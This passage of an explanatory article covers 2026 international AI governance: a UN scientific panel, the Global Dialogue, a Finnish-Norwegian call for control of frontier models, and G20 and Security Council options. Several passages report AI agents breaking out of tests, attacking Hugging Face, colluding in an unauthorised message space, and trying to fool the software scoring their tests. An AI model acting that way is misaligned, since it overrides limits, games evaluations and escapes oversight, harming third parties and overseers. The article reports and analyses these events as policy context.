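A majority can appoint a panel over American objections, but it can't make American companies cooperate. The panel reviews existing research and has no power to demand unpublished test results or examine a model, so a developer can withhold its most worrying results.

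Each year, the panel must write a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report, for example, that a model raised novices' success at a laboratory task from 1% to 20% and that experts disagree about what this means for real attacks, but it couldn't tell governments to ban the model. The UN's climate science panel follows a similar rule, which helps governments accept its findings without first agreeing on what to do about them.

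If rival governments trusted the panel, its reports could also narrow their disagreement over the size of the risk. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which is a bad sign for that trust, although American officials could still use the findings without endorsing the panel.

The panel also had little time to prepare its first report. It is supposed to present its report at the Global Dialogue, and the first dialogue took place less than five months after the Assembly appointed the members. The panel can publish shorter briefs between annual reports, which may suit a fast-moving technology better.

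### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The agenda covers safety, human rights, skills, infrastructure and ways to make national rules work together. At the end, the co-chairs summarize the discussion, but governments don't negotiate a binding text.

A meeting open to everyone gives a voice to the many countries that belong to none of the smaller AI initiatives. A health minister from a country with no AI laboratory can describe what its hospitals need and hear directly from developers. But with so many participants and every AI issue on the agenda, the meeting has little time for the few dangers that need a common minimum standard.

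Neither body may deal with military AI, which excludes some of the most dangerous uses. They also cannot license a model, inspect a data centre, order a company to report an accident or punish a country. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in the same month as the Geneva meeting. The panel could study the published accounts and delegates could discuss them, but neither body could demand the companies' logs.

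UN members could change these mandates. They plan to review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, after a second dialogue in New York. They could make a modest improvement by letting the panel receive confidential incident reports that governments choose to share. This would not require inspectors, and governments could still withhold anything they considered secret.

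### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The text published by Finland's president has fewer than 300 words and contains separate requests to companies, governments and UN members.

| Addressed to | Request | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access | Who makes the tests mandatory, and what follows a bad result |
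| Governments and regional organisations | Coordinated standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise in every region | Whether they must pass new laws |
| UN members | Use existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Its legal form, its powers and the thresholds |

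National authorities would keep nearly all the practical power under this arrangement. Only a government or a regional body such as the EU could license developers, block releases or impose fines, under its own law. The leaders did not propose giving the new institution these powers. It would supply common standards and bring countries together when a model became dangerous.

The leaders wrote that the institution should be able to "enable verification", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, described it as one that would verify compliance itself. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors, or it could mean approving test laboratories and publishing common methods so that national authorities could check one another. A government that would never admit UN inspectors might accept the milder version, and the wording lets supporters postpone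 the argument over which is meant.

The request to companies uses the word "mandatory", but it would have little force without a national law behind it. A company can't impose a legal duty on itself, and the request to governments doesn't mention legislation. A developer could adopt a protocol that made tests compulsory for its own staff, then change it when a test delayed a launch.

The leaders mentioned the recent break-ins but didn't ask developers to contain or monitor their tests, so a developer could follow the request exactly and still let an agent escape.

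The same incidents better support the request for independent evaluators. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack and published their results on 26 August. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message space and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were looking for ways to fool the software that scored their tests, and some risked failing their own tasks to pass information to others. Outsiders had little chance of learning this without the company's records. The investigators cautioned that they had examined only a limited period and that the volume of data kept them from finding everything, so even generous access doesn't guarantee a full account.

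### How the Call would work in practice

Suppose a developer in Singapore, whose prime minister signed the Call, is about to publish the weights of a new model. Independent evaluators find that the model can take over poorly protected hospital networks without human help. The developer sends the results to the Singaporean government, which shares them with other countries, and the new institution calls a meeting within a week.

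At that meeting, governments could compare evidence, warn their hospitals and press Singapore to delay the release. But Singapore currently relies on voluntary guidance for frontier AI, so its government would have to persuade the developer or find a legal power to stop the release. The other countries could restrict the model in their own markets, but that would do little once anyone could download it.

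The result depends even more on when somebody discovers the ability. If that happens before release, a week may be enough to organise a response, but after release people could make thousands of copies before the delegates meet.

The institution would also need a rule for when to call a meeting. The Call refers to capability thresholds without defining any, and the countries that promised at Seoul in 2024 to develop shared thresholds never did. Without them, one government could demand an emergency meeting over a model that another considered ordinary. The institution's first useful job might therefore be to run the same test in several national laboratories and propose a threshold based on the results.

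### Who signed, and whether France did

At its launch, the Call had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The launch announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives "22 leaders from 20 countries", which is slightly imprecise because von der Leyen doesn't represent a country.

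The text stayed open, so the number soon changed. The Dutch government published a version with 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. By 25 September, the Norwegian government's list had grown to 26 countries plus the Commission president, Perspektif reported.

France did not sign at first, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported, but gave its support on 23 September. Reports differ on whether it signed because some appeared before that date. On 25 September, President Macron argued for an "international organisation" for AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026).

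The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed the text on 25 September. Von der Leyen's signature doesn't commit every EU country to it. This matters less than it seems for frontier models, because the EU's AI Office already supervises them in Italy and Poland as well as in the EU countries that signed.

The signatories are more varied than the G7. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates supported the Call from the start. The Emirati signature could be useful because the country has its own AI developers but no equivalent of the EU's frontier rules. If its government turned the request for testing into law, the Call would have led to a binding requirement, which companies' voluntary promises had not.

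### Three legal routes to a new body

Governments could create the proposed institution by a General Assembly resolution, by a treaty or, less plausibly, through the Security Council.

Creating the body through the UN General Assembly is the fastest route. Members created the scientific panel this way, and no country has a veto there. But the Assembly can generally only recommend action to states, so the body couldn't compel anyone to test a model or admit an evaluator. It could still run an incident register and publish standards for governments to adopt.

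A treaty could give the proposed oversight body real powers over the countries that joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, began this way. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, and its founding statute took effect in July 1957. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in September 2026 would start work in spring 2030. Its members would also have to decide whether to wait for the United States and China or begin without them.

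The Security Council can bind every UN member, including those that object. A binding decision needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Those rules make action on AI unlikely today, but the Council has sometimes imposed duties on the whole world under them.

In April 2004, the UN Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, voted unanimously for Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state groups obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state chooses the wording of its own laws and reports to a committee. This two-level framework covers a narrow subject and needed no new treaty.

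An AI version could require every state to prevent the release of models that give such groups substantial help with a biological weapon. National authorities would choose the tests and penalties. Governments worried about sovereignty might find this easier to accept than inspections by a new agency, and they already share the aim of preventing terrorism.

Resolution 1540 is a limited precedent. Many countries were slow to carry it out, and its committee can't punish them. Some governments also objected to the Council's 15 members making law for every other country. The resolution concerns non-state groups, so a similar measure wouldn't cover a government or a lawful company that lost control of an AI system. The Council would have to impose a separate duty to cover those cases, and that duty would affect the most valuable companies in the two countries most able to block it.

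### AI company heads at the Security Council

The Council heard from the heads of three large AI companies on 23 September. They warned that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common measurements, quick incident reports and a way to check compliance.

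The choice of forum mattered because the speakers at the Security Council treated advanced AI as a matter of peace and security, the one area where the UN can impose duties on all its members. When a company asks for rules at a technology conference, by contrast, governments can ignore the subject. The Council is also exempt from the rule that keeps the scientific panel and the dialogue away from military AI.

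But the meeting was a briefing, and the Council imposed no duties on developers. The discussion also exposed disagreements among the United States, China and Russia that would make it harder to impose any.

The company heads could each have promised the Council that they would send a joint UN body the results of their dangerous-capability tests before every major release. Governments could then have tried the arrangement without first agreeing on a treaty. The promise would have been voluntary, and companies that didn't take part might have gained an advantage, but it would have been better evidence of commitment than asking others to make rules.

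### The deadline from Bridgetown

In November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks.

The UN's record suggests how hard this will be. Members agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue in September 2024, then took another 11 months to settle the rules for both and about six more to appoint the panel's members. The first dialogue opened more than 21 months after the original agreement. Neither body has any power over states or companies, so governments had much less to argue about than they would when negotiating a framework with binding duties.

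Guterres can't impose the deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will have to decide whether to push for it. The request still has some use because it gives voters and campaigners a date against which to measure officials' progress.

A full treaty within a year is unlikely. A smaller package might be possible, with one definition of a serious AI incident, a shared reporting form, a short list of dangerous abilities and a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments could agree on this at the UN while leaving enforcement to national law. They could also reach part of the agreement elsewhere, and Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to try.

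### Sovereignty and the Manchester Compact

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the EU. On 2 September 2026, during the American presidency, its ministers issued a statement on AI that stressed each country's sovereign right to govern AI on its own territory. Less than three months later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact. He wants G20 members to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

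Britain did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian Call, but Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the G20 presidency. After President Macron's meeting on AI safety in November, London planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Three days later, Britain and Norway, one of the Call's two founders, promised closer cooperation on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Staying outside the Call may help Britain act as a broker with Washington, which would have more reason to distrust a chair that had already endorsed a new international institution.

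The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both countries whose support Chatham House considers necessary. At least six of the group's 19 member countries have also endorsed the Call: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. But the G20 works by consensus, so either of the two leading powers could block the text.

The compact's four subjects conflict with sovereignty to different degrees. Beneficial use is the easiest to reconcile with it, since each country can decide which hospitals, schools or industries to support. Human oversight should be acceptable too if governments can choose how to achieve it. One might require a person to approve an AI agent's dangerous actions, and another might require an emergency shutdown system.

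Disclosure is harder because a government could require its developers to report incidents at home without telling anyone abroad. This would fully respect its sovereignty but would not help a foreign hospital facing the same flaw. The compact would have to require governments to share at least the facts that others need to protect themselves, with exceptions for secrets such as the exact method of an attack.

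"Independent checks" could mean many things. An American institute that tests an American model is independent of the company but not of the government. China could make the same arrangement for its own developers, and each country might then distrust the other's institute. A rule requiring foreign evaluators would provide more assurance, but both countries would probably reject it.

A workable first version might read: "Each member will ensure that evaluators independent of the developer test its frontier models for agreed severe risks, and will share a summary of the results with other members." National authorities would choose the evaluators and keep the detailed results. Each country would remain in charge of its own developers, but the others would get a warning they don't reliably get now. The US government could still object to "ensure", because its pre-release testing is currently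 voluntary.

There is also an older argument that sovereignty supports some shared duties. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. The United States brought a claim, and Canada had to pay compensation. The international tribunal that heard the case ruled in 1941 that a country has no right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another.

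The principle supports the case for a common minimum. A government that tells others to respect its borders can't easily claim a right to send serious harm across theirs. The Trail tribunal, though, required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which damaged crops and forests could provide. Governments can't wait for equivalent evidence from an engineered pandemic before they act. Sovereignty can justify a duty to prevent such harm, but governments still have to agree in advance on what prevention requires.

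The wording of the two G20 texts can be reconciled, and fairly easily if Britain accepts general language. Agreeing on a text that would require any member to change its behaviour would be harder. Burnham would also be asking other countries for checks that British law doesn't require, since developers give Britain's AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily. His request would be more credible if Britain passed such a requirement before the summit.

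### The complaint that nothing is binding

Many safety campaigners welcome these efforts but think they are far too weak. Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, responded to the leaders' UN speeches in *Statement*. He welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but argued that the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further, calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

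The Paris Call drew the same objection in November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, but that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism is a fairly specific commitment that inspectors could test, but under the Paris Call no authority can order a company to show that its mechanism works.

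Supporters can reply that voluntary texts sometimes become law. The EU and California wrote part of the companies' Seoul promises into law within about 20 months. A government that has endorsed independent testing will also find it harder to call the idea unreasonable when a bill reaches its parliament.

This is a fair defence of declarations as a first step, but a less convincing defence of stopping there. The Seoul promises became enforceable because the EU and California had lawmakers and regulators who could act on them. No global body has that authority, so each signatory of the Call would have to pass and enforce its own laws. In a year, the best measure of the Call will be how many national laws require independent testing and how many foreign governments receive the results.

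Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also shows why governments may prefer mild language. Its supporters present safety as a foundation for the wider adoption of AI and promise to protect research and innovation. A moratorium would require them to give up benefits they expect soon, while a testing standard might help them persuade hospitals and businesses to use the technology. Campaigners who think current methods can't control superintelligence will see this as the wrong priority. Better drafting won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous frontier AI is.

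### The missing powers

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported doubts about global rules for frontier AI that do not include the United States and China. This objection is serious for the worst dangers, because twenty-six governments can test every model developed on their territory and still be exposed to one that an American or Chinese company releases.

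They do have some influence. The European Commission can already restrict a dangerous model's access to the EU market, and the Brussels effect would be stronger if the Call's other supporters adopted compatible rules. American companies have also signed the Paris Call even though their government rejects global governance, so companies can take part even when their government doesn't.

But market pressure has little effect on military projects, internal use or free downloads. A smaller coalition is therefore more useful for building methods and habits of cooperation than for containing the main danger. It could show the United States and China that joint tests and shared incident reports don't leak every commercial secret. If neither country joined, the coalition's members would be better prepared, but the danger would remain.

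### Overlapping forums

Several of these efforts overlap. The UN panel and the international report that governments commissioned at Bletchley both review the science. The Global Dialogue and the AI summits cover many of the same subjects. The Call, the Paris declaration and the Manchester Compact all involve testing or controlling advanced models. China has also created a separate cooperation organisation in Shanghai.

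The burden is heaviest for small countries. A ministry with two AI specialists can't follow every meeting, answer every questionnaire and also write a national law, and it may miss the meeting where the important decision is made.

There is also a reasonable case for using several forums. The UN gives every country a seat, the G20 includes the United States and China in a much smaller group, and a coalition of willing states can act without either forum. If one process stalls, another may continue. The leaders who signed the Call also asked UN members to use existing mechanisms and only to "explore" a new one.

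Some duplication is useful. Two groups of scientists can catch each other's mistakes, and a finding that both reach independently deserves more confidence. Duplicate incident reports, however, add work for the people containing an accident. California and the EU already require separate reports, and New York will add its own in January 2027. Separate forms for the Call and the Manchester Compact would add two more. The Call's supporters and the G20 could share one form instead, even if they never agreed on a single institution to receive the reports.
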